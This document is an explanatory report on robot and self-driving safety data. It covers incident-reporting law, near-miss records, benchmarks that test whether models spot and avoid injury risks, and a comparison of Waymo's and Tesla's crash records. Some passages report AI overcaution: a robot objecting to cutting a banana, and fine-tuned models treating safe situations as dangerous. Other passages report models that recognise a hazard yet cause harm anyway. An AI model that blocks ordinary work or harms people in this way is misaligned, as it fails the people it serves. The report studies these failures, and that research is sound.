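People have reasons not to report incidents. Workers may fear blame, managers may earn bonuses for low injury counts, and a parent may not want to admit that the child was alone in the kitchen. Robot makers, like carmakers, also face the problem that the company that records the most incidents looks the most dangerous. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, warns on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page that a manufacturer with advanced data recording may report more crashes than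 one that relies on customers to call.

### What the law requires

The most developed reporting rule for autonomous machines covers cars. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to a list of named companies. They must report a crash on a US public road if an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The deadlines depend on what happened:

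| Crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is struck, or an air bag deploys | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Five days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
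| Near miss | No report | No report |

A company must report a crash even if it has heard only an unverified allegation of one. Fines run up to $27,874 per violation per day. The company can ask NHTSA to keep its written account of the crash confidential, which would keep outsiders from reading the part they would most like to learn from.

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that this forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, even though the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Under the amendment, companies also no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed, a change that Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA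 Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026) puts the expected volume at about 9,574 reports a year from 110 companies, with each report taking two hours.

NHTSA doesn't collect mileage under the order, so a doubling of a company's reports could mean that its cars became more dangerous or that they drove twice as far. A robot rule should avoid this mistake by requiring makers to report how many hours their robots worked.

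The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and covers both home and factory robots. If a machine works with some autonomy and its behaviour can evolve, its maker must make it possible to record data about its safety software's decisions and keep the data for a year. The maker must also keep a log of safety-software versions for five years. The regulation reserves these records for proving to the authorities that the machine complies, so it gives rival makers no access to them.

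Robot makers will probably have to report incidents under EU law. The AI Act already contains this duty for high-risk systems, but an amendment published in July 2026 moves the rules for machinery to the Machinery Regulation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements there, including incident reporting, to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as death or serious injury. Unless the Commission widens that definition, a maker would have to report a robot that badly scalds someone, but not one that spills hot water and narrowly misses them.

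Standards for humanoids are further behind. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes a review of five relevant international standards, none of which had been published. ISO, the international standards body, has a draft for robots that must actively balance, but it excludes homes and inherently dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. ISO's revised standard for service robots, which was in its final approval phase, does cover personal use. Another draft, from ISO (2026), covers the quality, security and privacy of datasets for training humanoids.

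China released a national framework of humanoid standards in February 2026 that covers safety and ethics, according to TechNode's *China releases first national standard framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026). In June, a platform began giving each humanoid a lifelong identity, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). This would help investigators trace a robot that had changed owners. Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026) reported that the United States banned foreign-made humanoids in July. The ban restricts who can sell robots, but it does not replace a reporting system.

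### A record that a policy could learn from

None of these rules would produce a good training example. To see what one would contain, suppose the home robot is carrying a pot of hot water at half a metre per second when a child stands up and, two seconds later, walks towards it. The robot stops in a quarter of a second. Water slops over the rim and lands 30 centimetres from the child.

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
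|---|---|---|
| Robot and software | Model, policy version, safety-shield version | Shows whether a later update fixed the problem |
| Exposure | 412 trips with hot liquid that month, 37 of them with a child in the room | Turns counts into rates |
| Trigger | Hard stop | Shows which kinds of event the log would miss |
| Recording | Camera images, joint positions and commands, from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after | Gives the policy the same inputs it had then |
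| Control | Policy until the shield ordered the stop; no takeover | Separates learned actions from overrides |
| Load | Water at 85°C, 2 cm below the rim of a 24 cm pot | Distinguishes a scald from a wet floor |
| People | One child, 2.5 m away on standing up and 0.6 m at the closest | Captures the warning signs |
| Outcome | Water on the floor, no injury | Records actual harm |
| Task | Not completed | Keeps task failure separate from danger |
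| Potential harm | Serious burn if the child had been 30 cm closer; two reviewers agreed | Sets the weight in training |
| Safer action | Brake over a full second when the child stands up, then put the pot at the back of the counter | Gives the policy something to copy |
| Witness | The parent says the child wanted a toy that was behind the robot | Adds a cause that the sensors missed |
| Permission | The maker may train on the recording; other makers may see only moving stick figures | Sets the limits on use |

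The "safer action" field is the most useful part of the record. By the earlier estimate, the water spills here if the robot stops in a quarter of a second, but not if it takes a full second. If the record contained only "spill near child", the robot might learn never to brake hard, which would be dangerous if a child were already under the pot.

Software could fill in most of the fields in a near-miss record. If a reviewer paid $40 an hour needed two hours for the rest, the same time companies need for a crash report, each record would cost $80. For every near miss, the maker should also save perhaps ten uneventful trips with a hot pot and a child in the room, so that robots don't learn to be overcautious.

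Robot near-miss reports are harder to anonymise than aviation reports. A NASA analyst can delete a name from a written report, but a robot's video of a near miss with a child in a kitchen shows the child's face and home. Replacing the footage with a moving stick figure hides both while keeping the child's path and head direction, which blurring can lose. The family could still recognise an unusual event as its own.

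### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

A pilot can explain a mistake in a near-miss report, but a robot policy can't do this reliably. A vision-language-action model could generate an explanation, but it might not match whatever produced the movement. However, developers can rerun the policy on the saved recording and change one thing at a time, which is impossible with a pilot. For example, if they edit a child out of the images and the policy produces the same path, the child wasn't affecting the path.

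The incentives also differ, because aviation reporting protects the person who made the mistake, while with robots the party with most to fear is the maker. Excusing a company for selling a dangerous robot would be a much bigger concession than sparing a pilot a suspension. A narrower rule seems workable, where regulators couldn't use a maker's near-miss reports as evidence against it, but accidents would get no protection. Families should be able to report directly to the independent body, so that the maker can't decide which reports count.

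Robot makers could share near-miss reports even though they compete, as airlines do. The warning that could have saved Flight 514 circulated only within one airline, but US airlines now pool reports and flight data through a programme that a nonprofit runs for the FAA. Robot logs are more sensitive because they are also valuable training data, so makers could share the scenario and keep the raw log private. Every maker could use the child's path and the water level, and a rival's robot with different arms couldn't copy the recorded joint movements anyway.

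The biggest difference between aviation and robot fleets is how reports are used. An aviation investigator can use one good report to get a confusing procedure rewritten for every pilot in the country. Training a robot's network takes many examples because each one adjusts it only a little. The 8,150 alerts that NASA has issued in fifty years would make a dataset about the size of RoboShackles, which a video model generated. Robot developers would do better to build a simulation from each report and vary the child's speed and the water level. At the price given earlier, a thousand variations would cost $800, plus the cost of modelling.

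Some reports should lead to a rule instead of training. If several families describe water slopping over the rim near a child, the reporting program could send every maker an alert to have its robots refuse to carry hot water without a lid. That would protect children the same week, even in homes where the robot's policy had never been trained on a spill.

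## Can robots learn to avoid harm from records and videos of human accidents?

A robot fleet needs years to collect its own near misses, but many records of human injuries already exist. The US National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) has collected emergency department reports since 2001, and now gathers about 500,000 a year from around 100 hospitals. People also post videos of their falls, spills and crashes online.

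Accident records and videos could teach a robot to recognise a hazard, to predict what will happen next, or to choose a safer action. The evidence is good for recognition, mixed for prediction and weak for choosing actions.

### Turning hospital records into safety questions

Google DeepMind used NEISS reports to build part of ASIMOV, a set of tests and training data for robot safety. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, started with 338,265 cases from 2023 and turned them into questions as follows:

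1. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a hospital's short account, such as one about a 19-year-old who grabbed a hot flat iron.
2. It writes a similar situation in the first person, from the viewpoint of the injured person or of someone nearby, such as a parent.
3. It adds actions that would make the injury more or less likely. The question is whether each action is undesirable.
4. To make some questions harder, a model adds a fact that reverses the right answer.

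A scald report might become the situation "I am carrying boiling water and my toddler is on the kitchen floor", paired with the actions "keep walking" and "put the pot at the back of the counter". The training set has about 362,000 situations and 2.3 million actions, none of them labelled by people. On the validation set, which has only 50 situations and 163 human labels, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 89.7% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 90.6%.

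The team also produced "constitutions", lists of plain-language rules that go into the model's prompt. The best one raised Gemini's score to 94.7%, about eight more correct answers out of 163. However, these rules came from photographs of ordinary homes and offices, not from the hospital records. A model suggested dangerous edits to the photographs, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and wrote rules to prevent the resulting harm. In some versions, a model then searched for cases where a rule gave the wrong answer and amended the rule. Written rules can also make a system overcautious. In a live demonstration, the system objected to cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items.

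These scores measure how well a model judges a written description. A description that mentions boiling water and a toddler already identifies the two things that matter in the kitchen, but a robot has to find them in its camera images.

### Adding pictures and timing

Hospital reports contain no pictures, and most records of laboratory incidents are also text, so researchers generate images from written accounts. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) made 1,207 images from 362 laboratory scenarios in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*. *Scene Graph-Guided Generative AI Framework for Synthesizing and Evaluating Industrial Hazard Scenarios* (2025) starts from 89,068 injury accounts held by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

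For ASIMOV-2.0, Google DeepMind also used a video generator to make 287 clips based on NEISS reports, each five to ten seconds long (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*). In 94 of them, someone faces a realistic risk of injury. The other 193 show potentially confusing situations without such a risk. Five people watched each clip and marked the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury.

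ASIMOV-2.0 also has 319 written scenarios, with separate questions about the danger and the effect of an action. The three leading models of the time identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of scenarios on average. But the best score was only 74% for judging how an action would change the risk, and 66% for judging how severe the injury would be after it. Accuracy at recognising risks was also lower in video than in text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

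Timing was harder still. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last useful moment was off by 0.75 seconds on average and fell within half a second of the correct time in 56% of clips. In 0.75 seconds, a robot moving at half a metre per second would carry the pot another 37 centimetres.

Newer models do better. In April, Graesser and Xu (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that Google's robotics models beat its general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash at perceiving injury risks, by 6% in text and 10% in video. In July, Hansen and Xu (2026) reported in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the next version could stop a humanoid when a person came near and resume work once the area was clear. On a separate timing test, which includes finding the moment to stop pouring coffee, the model's average error was 0.96 seconds.

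Google has since brought the ASIMOV tests closer to robot control. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests to control the robot, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind still tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work.

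### Models that recognise a danger and cause it anyway

A model's knowledge of human accidents doesn't reliably affect its actions. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, built 91 hazardous scenes for a simulated robot arm, using housing and product safety standards and home-insurance surveys. In one scene, a cat is in the path of a microwave door that the robot is told to close. The researchers asked twelve models whether each instruction was risky, then had the same models control the arm. The table shows six of the models.

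| Model | Judged the instruction risky | Refused for safety when in control | Caused the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |

In about half of the harmful runs, the model's written reasoning never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Telling the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings cut the average harm rate from 37.4% to 30.4%. So part of the problem is that the models overlook victims and hazards, which more injury records may not fix. VLAs did no better. Fine-tuning the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ on hazard-free demonstrations raised its harm rate from 19.0% to 34.6%, because it became better at completing the tasks. This agrees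 with HazardArena's results.

None of these tasks had a safe way to finish, so refusing was always right. A robot carrying a pot past a child usually has several safe options and must find one. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability using generated scenes. A model had to choose the right type of response, such as proceeding, adding precautions or calling a person, then explain the risk and propose a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting all three right in 56.1% of single images and 61.5% of sequences. In sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra's proposed next step failed 27.1% of the time even when it had correctly identified both the response type and the risk.

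After Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 examples with labelled responses, its score on single images rose from 20.8% to 44.6%. But the model also became more likely to treat safe situations as dangerous, as a home robot would if it called the parents to move a pot of cold water. In sequences where it was safe to proceed, the share in which it chose something else rose from 10.5% to 71.9%.

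### What fail videos and dashcams teach about outcomes

Video shows how an accident unfolds, while a hospital report can only summarise it. *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (2019) presents 20,338 clips from "fail" compilations on YouTube, averaging about nine seconds. Paid annotators marked the moment when each person's action stopped going to plan, according to *Tragedy Plus Time* (2022). Models can use these labels to learn to tell intentional from unintentional actions, find the moment of failure, or predict it. *Learning Goals from Failure* (2020) adds written descriptions of what people were trying to do and what went wrong.

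First-person recordings show mistakes from a viewpoint closer to a robot's. CaptainCook4D, a dataset by Peddi and colleagues, has 384 recordings (94.5 hours) of people following recipes in real kitchens, sometimes with mistakes. But a mistake in a recipe is usually a task failure, such as adding too much salt. A hazard such as a pot handle left sticking out over the floor might not count as a mistake.

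| Collection | Size | Where it comes from | What the labels give |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEISS, 2023 cases used for ASIMOV | 338,265 cases | US emergency departments | Diagnosis and a short account |
| Oops! | 20,338 clips, over 50 hours | YouTube compilations | When the action goes wrong |
| CaptainCook4D | 384 recordings, 94.5 hours | People cooking in real kitchens | Departures from the recipe |
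| MM-AU, training and validation sets | 9,837 videos | Crashes filmed from a vehicle | Timing of the hazard and the crash, and the road users involved |
| ASIMOV-2.0 video | 287 clips | A video generator | Injury risk, severity and last chance to intervene |

*From Sports to Safety* (2026) uses videos of sports accidents to score models separately on indicating a hazard, identifying its source and explaining its direct physical cause. Models score much higher on indicating a hazard than on explaining its cause. A robot needs to know the cause to choose the right response. For example, a robot carrying a pot should respond differently to a child running toward it than to its grip slipping.

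Dashcam footage allows the most careful tests of prediction. Vasileva (2026), in *Same Clip, Different Moment*, showed six current models five-second stretches of 925 real clips, most of them from driving. Three people judged a sample of the same stretches. One measure compares the risk rating a second before the marked start of the hazard with the rating half a second after it:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{rating rises}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{rating stays the same}).$$

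People scored 0.73 on average, and the models scored 0.06 to 0.18 lower. Guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 5.5 often warned too early. It was already warning in 57% of clips a second before the hazard began, compared with 25% for people. Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL gave too few warnings when an accident was close. Half a second before the accident, it was warning in only 19% of clips, compared with 84% for people.

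The dataset's labels may also mark the start of a hazard too late. In 29% of the crash clips that people rated, most raters warned before the labeled start. A policy trained on those labels could learn to treat the warning signs as safe.

Vasileva also tested whether the warnings depended on the hazard by using a video editor to erase the other road user from 207 clips. In a sample checked to confirm that the edit had worked, the share of clips with a warning just before impact fell by 17 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model, so some models were reacting largely to something else in the scene. Developers could run the same test on scald videos by erasing the child. If the model still gives a warning, it may have learned only that steam is dangerous.

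### From a scald on film to a robot movement

Suppose a video shows a parent turning from the stove with a pot of water when a toddler runs into the parent's legs and the water spills. A model can learn the cause and the outcome from the video. But imitation learning needs recorded actions, and the video doesn't record joint movements or grip forces. Even with that data, copying the parent's movement would teach the robot to cause the accident. The video also doesn't show what would have happened if the parent had waited.

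One way to recover movement is to track the person's hands and convert their path into a path for the gripper. *Learning from Failure* (2026) lists hand poses among the bridges that researchers have used between human video and robots, along with body motion and affordances, meaning the ways in which a person can use an object. This can teach a robot roughly where to hold a pot, but spills depend on acceleration, which is much harder to recover. If tracking is off by up to $\varepsilon$ in each frame and frames are $\Delta t$ apart, the error in acceleration calculated from three successive frames can reach

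$$\frac{4\varepsilon}{\Delta t^2}.$$

If the positions tracked in a video of an accident are off by up to one centimetre, the acceleration calculated from three consecutive frames at 30 frames per second can be wrong by as much as 36 metres per second squared. By comparison, a robot moving at half a metre per second can stop in a quarter of a second by decelerating at only 2 metres per second squared. Smoothing the tracked path reduces the error, but it also blurs a jolt that caused a spill.

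Recovering actions from video works better for cars. A dashcam is fixed to the car, so the camera's movement reveals the car's path. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) uses estimated paths to train a world model on 6,194 crash clips from the MM-AU dataset, alongside ordinary driving. *BADAS-3.0* (2026), a driving planner, trains partly on 87,000 stretches of dashcam video whose paths its developers reconstructed in 3D and scaled with GPS. Cars also have similar bodies and controls, so one car can usually follow another's path. In a kitchen, the camera is often on a wall or in a bystander's hand, and the person carrying the pot has a very different body from the robot.

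A danger score avoids the need for human actions, because it rates only how dangerous a scene looks. *BADAS-3.0* learns one from 1.88 million dashcam stretches, labelled by an earlier model in the series. A home robot could use a score learned from scald videos to choose between movements:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[V(a) - \lambda\, d(\hat{v}_a)\right].$$

Here $V(a)$ is progress on the task, $\hat{v}_a$ is the video that a world model predicts after action $a$, $d$ is the danger score for that video, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to danger. SafeDojo's collision estimator uses the planned movement as well as the predicted images, but a score learned from human videos would depend only on the images. A world model's optimism bias could therefore make a dangerous movement look safe.

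There is little evidence from physical robots. Research on learning from human video mostly uses videos of people performing tasks, and none of the accident-video studies described here measured whether a physical robot hurt people less. It would be sensible to fill this gap by having a robot learn the danger score from records or videos of real scalds and the movements from staged trials with cold water.

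Differences between bodies also affect which actions are safe. Jindal and colleagues told models about a robot's limits, such as how much it could lift, and asked them to point to objects it could handle. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. After additional training on just 200 examples, one of Google's robotics models broke them less often than any of the others, so this problem may be fairly easy to fix. The harder problem is that some good robot actions may be rare in human videos. A waterproof robot could tip the boiling water over itself to protect the child, but few people would do that.

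### What accident records leave out

People post accidents far more often than uneventful trips across the kitchen. If $u_s$ is the chance that someone posts a scald and $u_n$ the chance that someone posts an uneventful trip, then

$$\text{odds of a scald in the dataset} = \frac{u_s}{u_n} \times \text{real odds}.$$

Suppose one in 10,000 trips carrying hot liquid past a child ends in a scald, and people post videos of one in 100 scalds but only one in a million uneventful trips. About half the posted videos would then show a scald. A model trained on them would be badly overcautious unless its developers added ordinary footage or reweighted the examples. They would also have to estimate the posting rates, which nobody records.

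Hospital records have a similar gap because they leave out near misses, such as when a parent puts a pot down in time or a splash misses. Sermanet and colleagues also rebalanced the types of injury in their data. This improves coverage of rare injuries, but the data no longer reflect how common each type is.

Cameras miss causes as well. A video may not show how hot the water was or why the toddler was running.

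Robots will also have accidents that people rarely have. A robot carrying a pot might open both hands because of a software fault, or correctly describe the danger to a child in the room and then lose track of the child. Records of human accidents will contain few examples of such failures, so developers still need the robot's own logs. Many human accidents come from tiredness or alcohol, and the robot doesn't need to learn to avoid those.

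### Consent from people filmed while getting hurt

The *Oops!* clips come from channels that compile other users' videos. A person who falls in one may never have agreed to its upload, let alone to its use in training a robot. If a video shows a toddler being scalded, a parent may have decided to post it on the child's behalf within hours of the accident.

Posting a video publicly doesn't mean agreeing to its use in training robots. Developers should ask the injured person, or the parents if that person is a child, for permission some time after the accident, and let them withdraw it later. The child should get the same choice when old enough. These rules would shrink the dataset and probably bias it, since the families of the most badly burned children may be the most likely to refuse.

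Written hospital records expose people less than video does, though an unusual accident may still identify someone. Training on these records also puts nobody at further physical risk. To teach a robot which situations are dangerous, developers should therefore start with text and use real footage only for what text can't convey, such as how quickly a toddler crosses a room.

Sinha and colleagues warn that when developers train robots directly on human video, problems with privacy, gaps in anonymisation, unrepresentative populations and differences between bodies make one another worse. Removing identities can also remove details that a robot needs. For example, the stick figures suggested earlier for sharing near misses can't teach a robot what a real toddler looks like.

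## What does the contrast between Waymo and Tesla show?

The crash records of Waymo and Tesla don't show whether robot developers should favour simulation or real-world data, because the two companies' data strategies overlap a lot and their crash records differ for many other reasons. Many people see the companies as opposites, with Waymo relying on simulation and a small fleet of expensive cars, and Tesla relying on recordings from millions of customers' cars. If that were the only difference between them, their crash records would be a natural experiment, meaning a comparison that nobody designed but that works like a controlled trial.

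### How Waymo uses roads and simulators

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, nearly all of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Austin. It simulates far more miles than it drives. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a program called the Critic, which looks for bad driving in the millions of miles the cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Engineers handle the hardest cases.

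Waymo prefers closed-loop simulation, in which the other road users react to what the car does. Open-loop simulation replays a recording, so they move the same way whatever the car does. In a replay from the kitchen, the child would likewise walk the same path even if the robot stopped, so the robot couldn't learn whether stopping helps.

In February 2026, Waymo announced its World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Most driving simulators learn only from their company's own road recordings. Genie 3 had already learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so Waymo's model can generate events that the fleet never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses), because the car's software uses both and can't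 be tested on video alone.

Engineers can control a simulation in three ways. They can change the car's actions, for example to see whether it could safely have kept going where it gave way. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. Or they can describe in words a change such as snow or nightfall. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there, so anyone's recording of a near miss could become a test.

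The announcement shows these abilities in clips but doesn't include measurements of how closely the generated road users behave like real ones, or how many crashes the model has prevented. The optimism bias that MiraBench found in robot world models would be a serious fault here, because a simulated driver who always brakes in time would make a risky manoeuvre look safe.

### How Tesla uses its customers' cars

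Tesla's main source of data is its customers' cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, said at a computer-vision conference in October 2025 that the fleet could supply 500 years of driving data every day, or about 4.4 million hours. At that rate, a hazard that occurs once per 100,000 hours would come up about 44 times a day, whereas the fleet of 1,000 home robots discussed earlier would encounter it once every 12.5 days.

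Almost all of this driving is uneventful, so Tesla uses triggers to choose what to collect. In 2021 Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, described 221 of them, including hard braking on a highway and disagreement between sensors. Two years earlier he had explained how the cars learn to predict that another driver will cut in. Tesla collected clips of cars changing lanes from its fleet, then rewound each clip and automatically labelled the earlier frames with what was about to happen. It then ran the trained network silently in customers' cars, in what it calls shadow mode, and collected the cases where the predictions were wrong.

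Takeovers are another source. Since 2023, Tesla's software has let drivers send a voice message after a takeover to explain what happened. This is similar to the earlier suggestion that operators mark the reason for each takeover, but drivers can also leave messages about annoyances such as a slow lane change, not just safety problems.

Tesla also uses simulation. Elluswamy described a world model trained on the fleet's recordings. Tesla uses it to test new versions of its driving software on old situations and to create more dangerous variants of those situations. He said the same approach carries over to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot.

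Both companies therefore use real driving to decide what to simulate, and simulation to test what they learned from real driving. They differ more clearly in who was driving when the real data were recorded. Waymo's driverless miles record how its own policy behaved and what happened as a result. Tesla's data come mostly from cars with a person driving or supervising the software, so they contain many more human demonstrations and takeovers but far fewer miles in which the policy had to deal with its own mistakes.

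### Waymo's safety record

Waymo compares its driverless cars with average human drivers in the same parts of the same cities. The counts below cover all driverless miles up to June 2026, and those in the first three rows are derived from the reductions Waymo reports.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
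| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury in a rear-end crash | 169 | 88 | 48% |

These effects are large, and chance can't explain them. Waymo reported them itself, but it publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the analysis. An independent study that counted crashes differently found a smaller reduction. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

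One objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that its air bags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an air bag deployed fell by as much as injury crashes did. That is a good answer, though empty miles could still have a small effect on the injury figures.

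The comparison is also limited because the human average includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones, so beating it doesn't prove that the cars are safer than an attentive driver. And Waymo considers its mileage too low to compare deaths. Its 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's best case.

The figures also leave out freeways, where Waymo had its most public trouble in 2026. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas affected: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls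 by the end of the month, one of which had no fix yet.

### Tesla's two safety records

Tesla has one record for customers' cars, in which a driver must supervise the software, and another for its robotaxis. Combining them would be misleading because a supervising driver prevents crashes. If the software makes ten mistakes per million miles that would each cause a crash, and the driver catches 95% of them, the cars crash once every two million miles. Without the driver, the same software would crash 20 times as often.

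*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) counts nearly 4,000 crashes in supervised driving that Tesla has reported under the federal order described earlier, about 85% of the industry's reports. (FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's name for its more advanced system, and Autopilot is the older one.) There were 207 in May 2026 alone, according to ArenaEV's *Inside Tesla's redacted record crash surge*, compared with 157 in all of 2021. Lambert notes that Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with such systems than any other company's, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean that Tesla's are more dangerous. The federal reports don't include the mileage needed to compare crash rates.

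They also omit most of what a researcher would want to know. NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla redacts all three on nearly every supervised report, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their written accounts. Lambert has been identifying some of the fatal crashes by matching the remaining details, such as the city, car and time, to local news stories.

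Tesla publishes its own comparison with human drivers, and its leaders have called FSD as much as ten times safer. In a letter to NHTSA that Senator Markey's office (2026) released, two senators list problems with the method:

- It compares Tesla's air-bag crashes with national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a category that includes many milder ones.
- It compares Teslas with the average American car, which is older and has fewer safety features.
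- It counts a crash only if FSD was on within five seconds of it, whereas the federal order uses 30 seconds.
- It depends on data that the car transmits, and a severe crash can destroy the transmitter.

The third problem is the most relevant to takeovers. If FSD steers into a bad position and the driver takes over but still crashes eight seconds later, Tesla's figure leaves the crash out. Each of these choices makes FSD look safer, but nobody can tell by how much without better data.

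The robotaxi record is easier to interpret. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor, and Tesla had reported 14 crashes by February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla also redacted the written accounts of these crashes until May, when it released all 17 it had filed by then. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concludes that the software wasn't at fault in most of them, though a few were worrying. In many, an inattentive human driver rear-ended or sideswiped the Tesla, a pattern that Electrek (2026) also finds in Waymo's reports.

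Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 43 robotaxi crashes up to September, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The driverless cars covered nearly two million miles in that time, so they had about 12 reported crashes per million miles. In November, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) added that the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, had been in eight crashes in its first two months. Some of those eight crashes may be among the 24 without a monitor.

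The figure of 12 can't be compared with Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, because most reported crashes injure nobody. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Motorhead mentions one driverless Tesla crash that injured someone. If it was the only one, Tesla's rate is about 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 2.8, so the true rate could be far below Waymo's or four times as high.

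Even the injury label can be hard to interpret. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a September report from Dallas as a minor injury with hospitalisation. The car had driven over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a rider later claimed to have sought medical care.

### Why this is not a natural experiment

A natural experiment needs comparable starting points, which Waymo and Tesla don't have. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and has driven about 135 times as many driverless miles as Tesla. It would be fairer to compare each company's first two million driverless miles, though Waymo drove those miles years earlier, with older technology and in different cities.

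The companies would also have to differ only in their data strategy, but they differ in many other ways. Each difference listed in this table could change the number of crashes even if both companies had trained on identical data.

| Difference | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Mainly cameras |
| Maps | Detailed maps of each service area | No dependence on such maps |
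| Where the cars drive | Selected cities, with freeways left out of the safety figures | Almost anywhere when supervised, a few cities when driverless |
| Remote staff | Advise the car | Sometimes drive it |
| Person in the car | No driver in the published record | A supervising driver, or a monitor in the early robotaxis |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million by June 2026 | Nearly 2 million by September 2026 |
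| Written accounts of crashes | Public | Redacted for supervised driving, public for robotaxis since May 2026 |

Sensors may matter most. From October 2024 to March 2026, NHTSA investigated about 2.4 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the suspected defect was that FSD didn't detect that its view had degraded and so didn't warn the driver properly. More recordings of fog might teach a car to slow down sooner, but radar would let it detect the car ahead. If Waymo has fewer crashes in fog, radar could fully explain the difference.

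Waymo also has a separate program that checks every path its driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that risk a collision. It works much like the safety shield described earlier. A good shield could prevent many crashes even if a company trained its policy on poor data.

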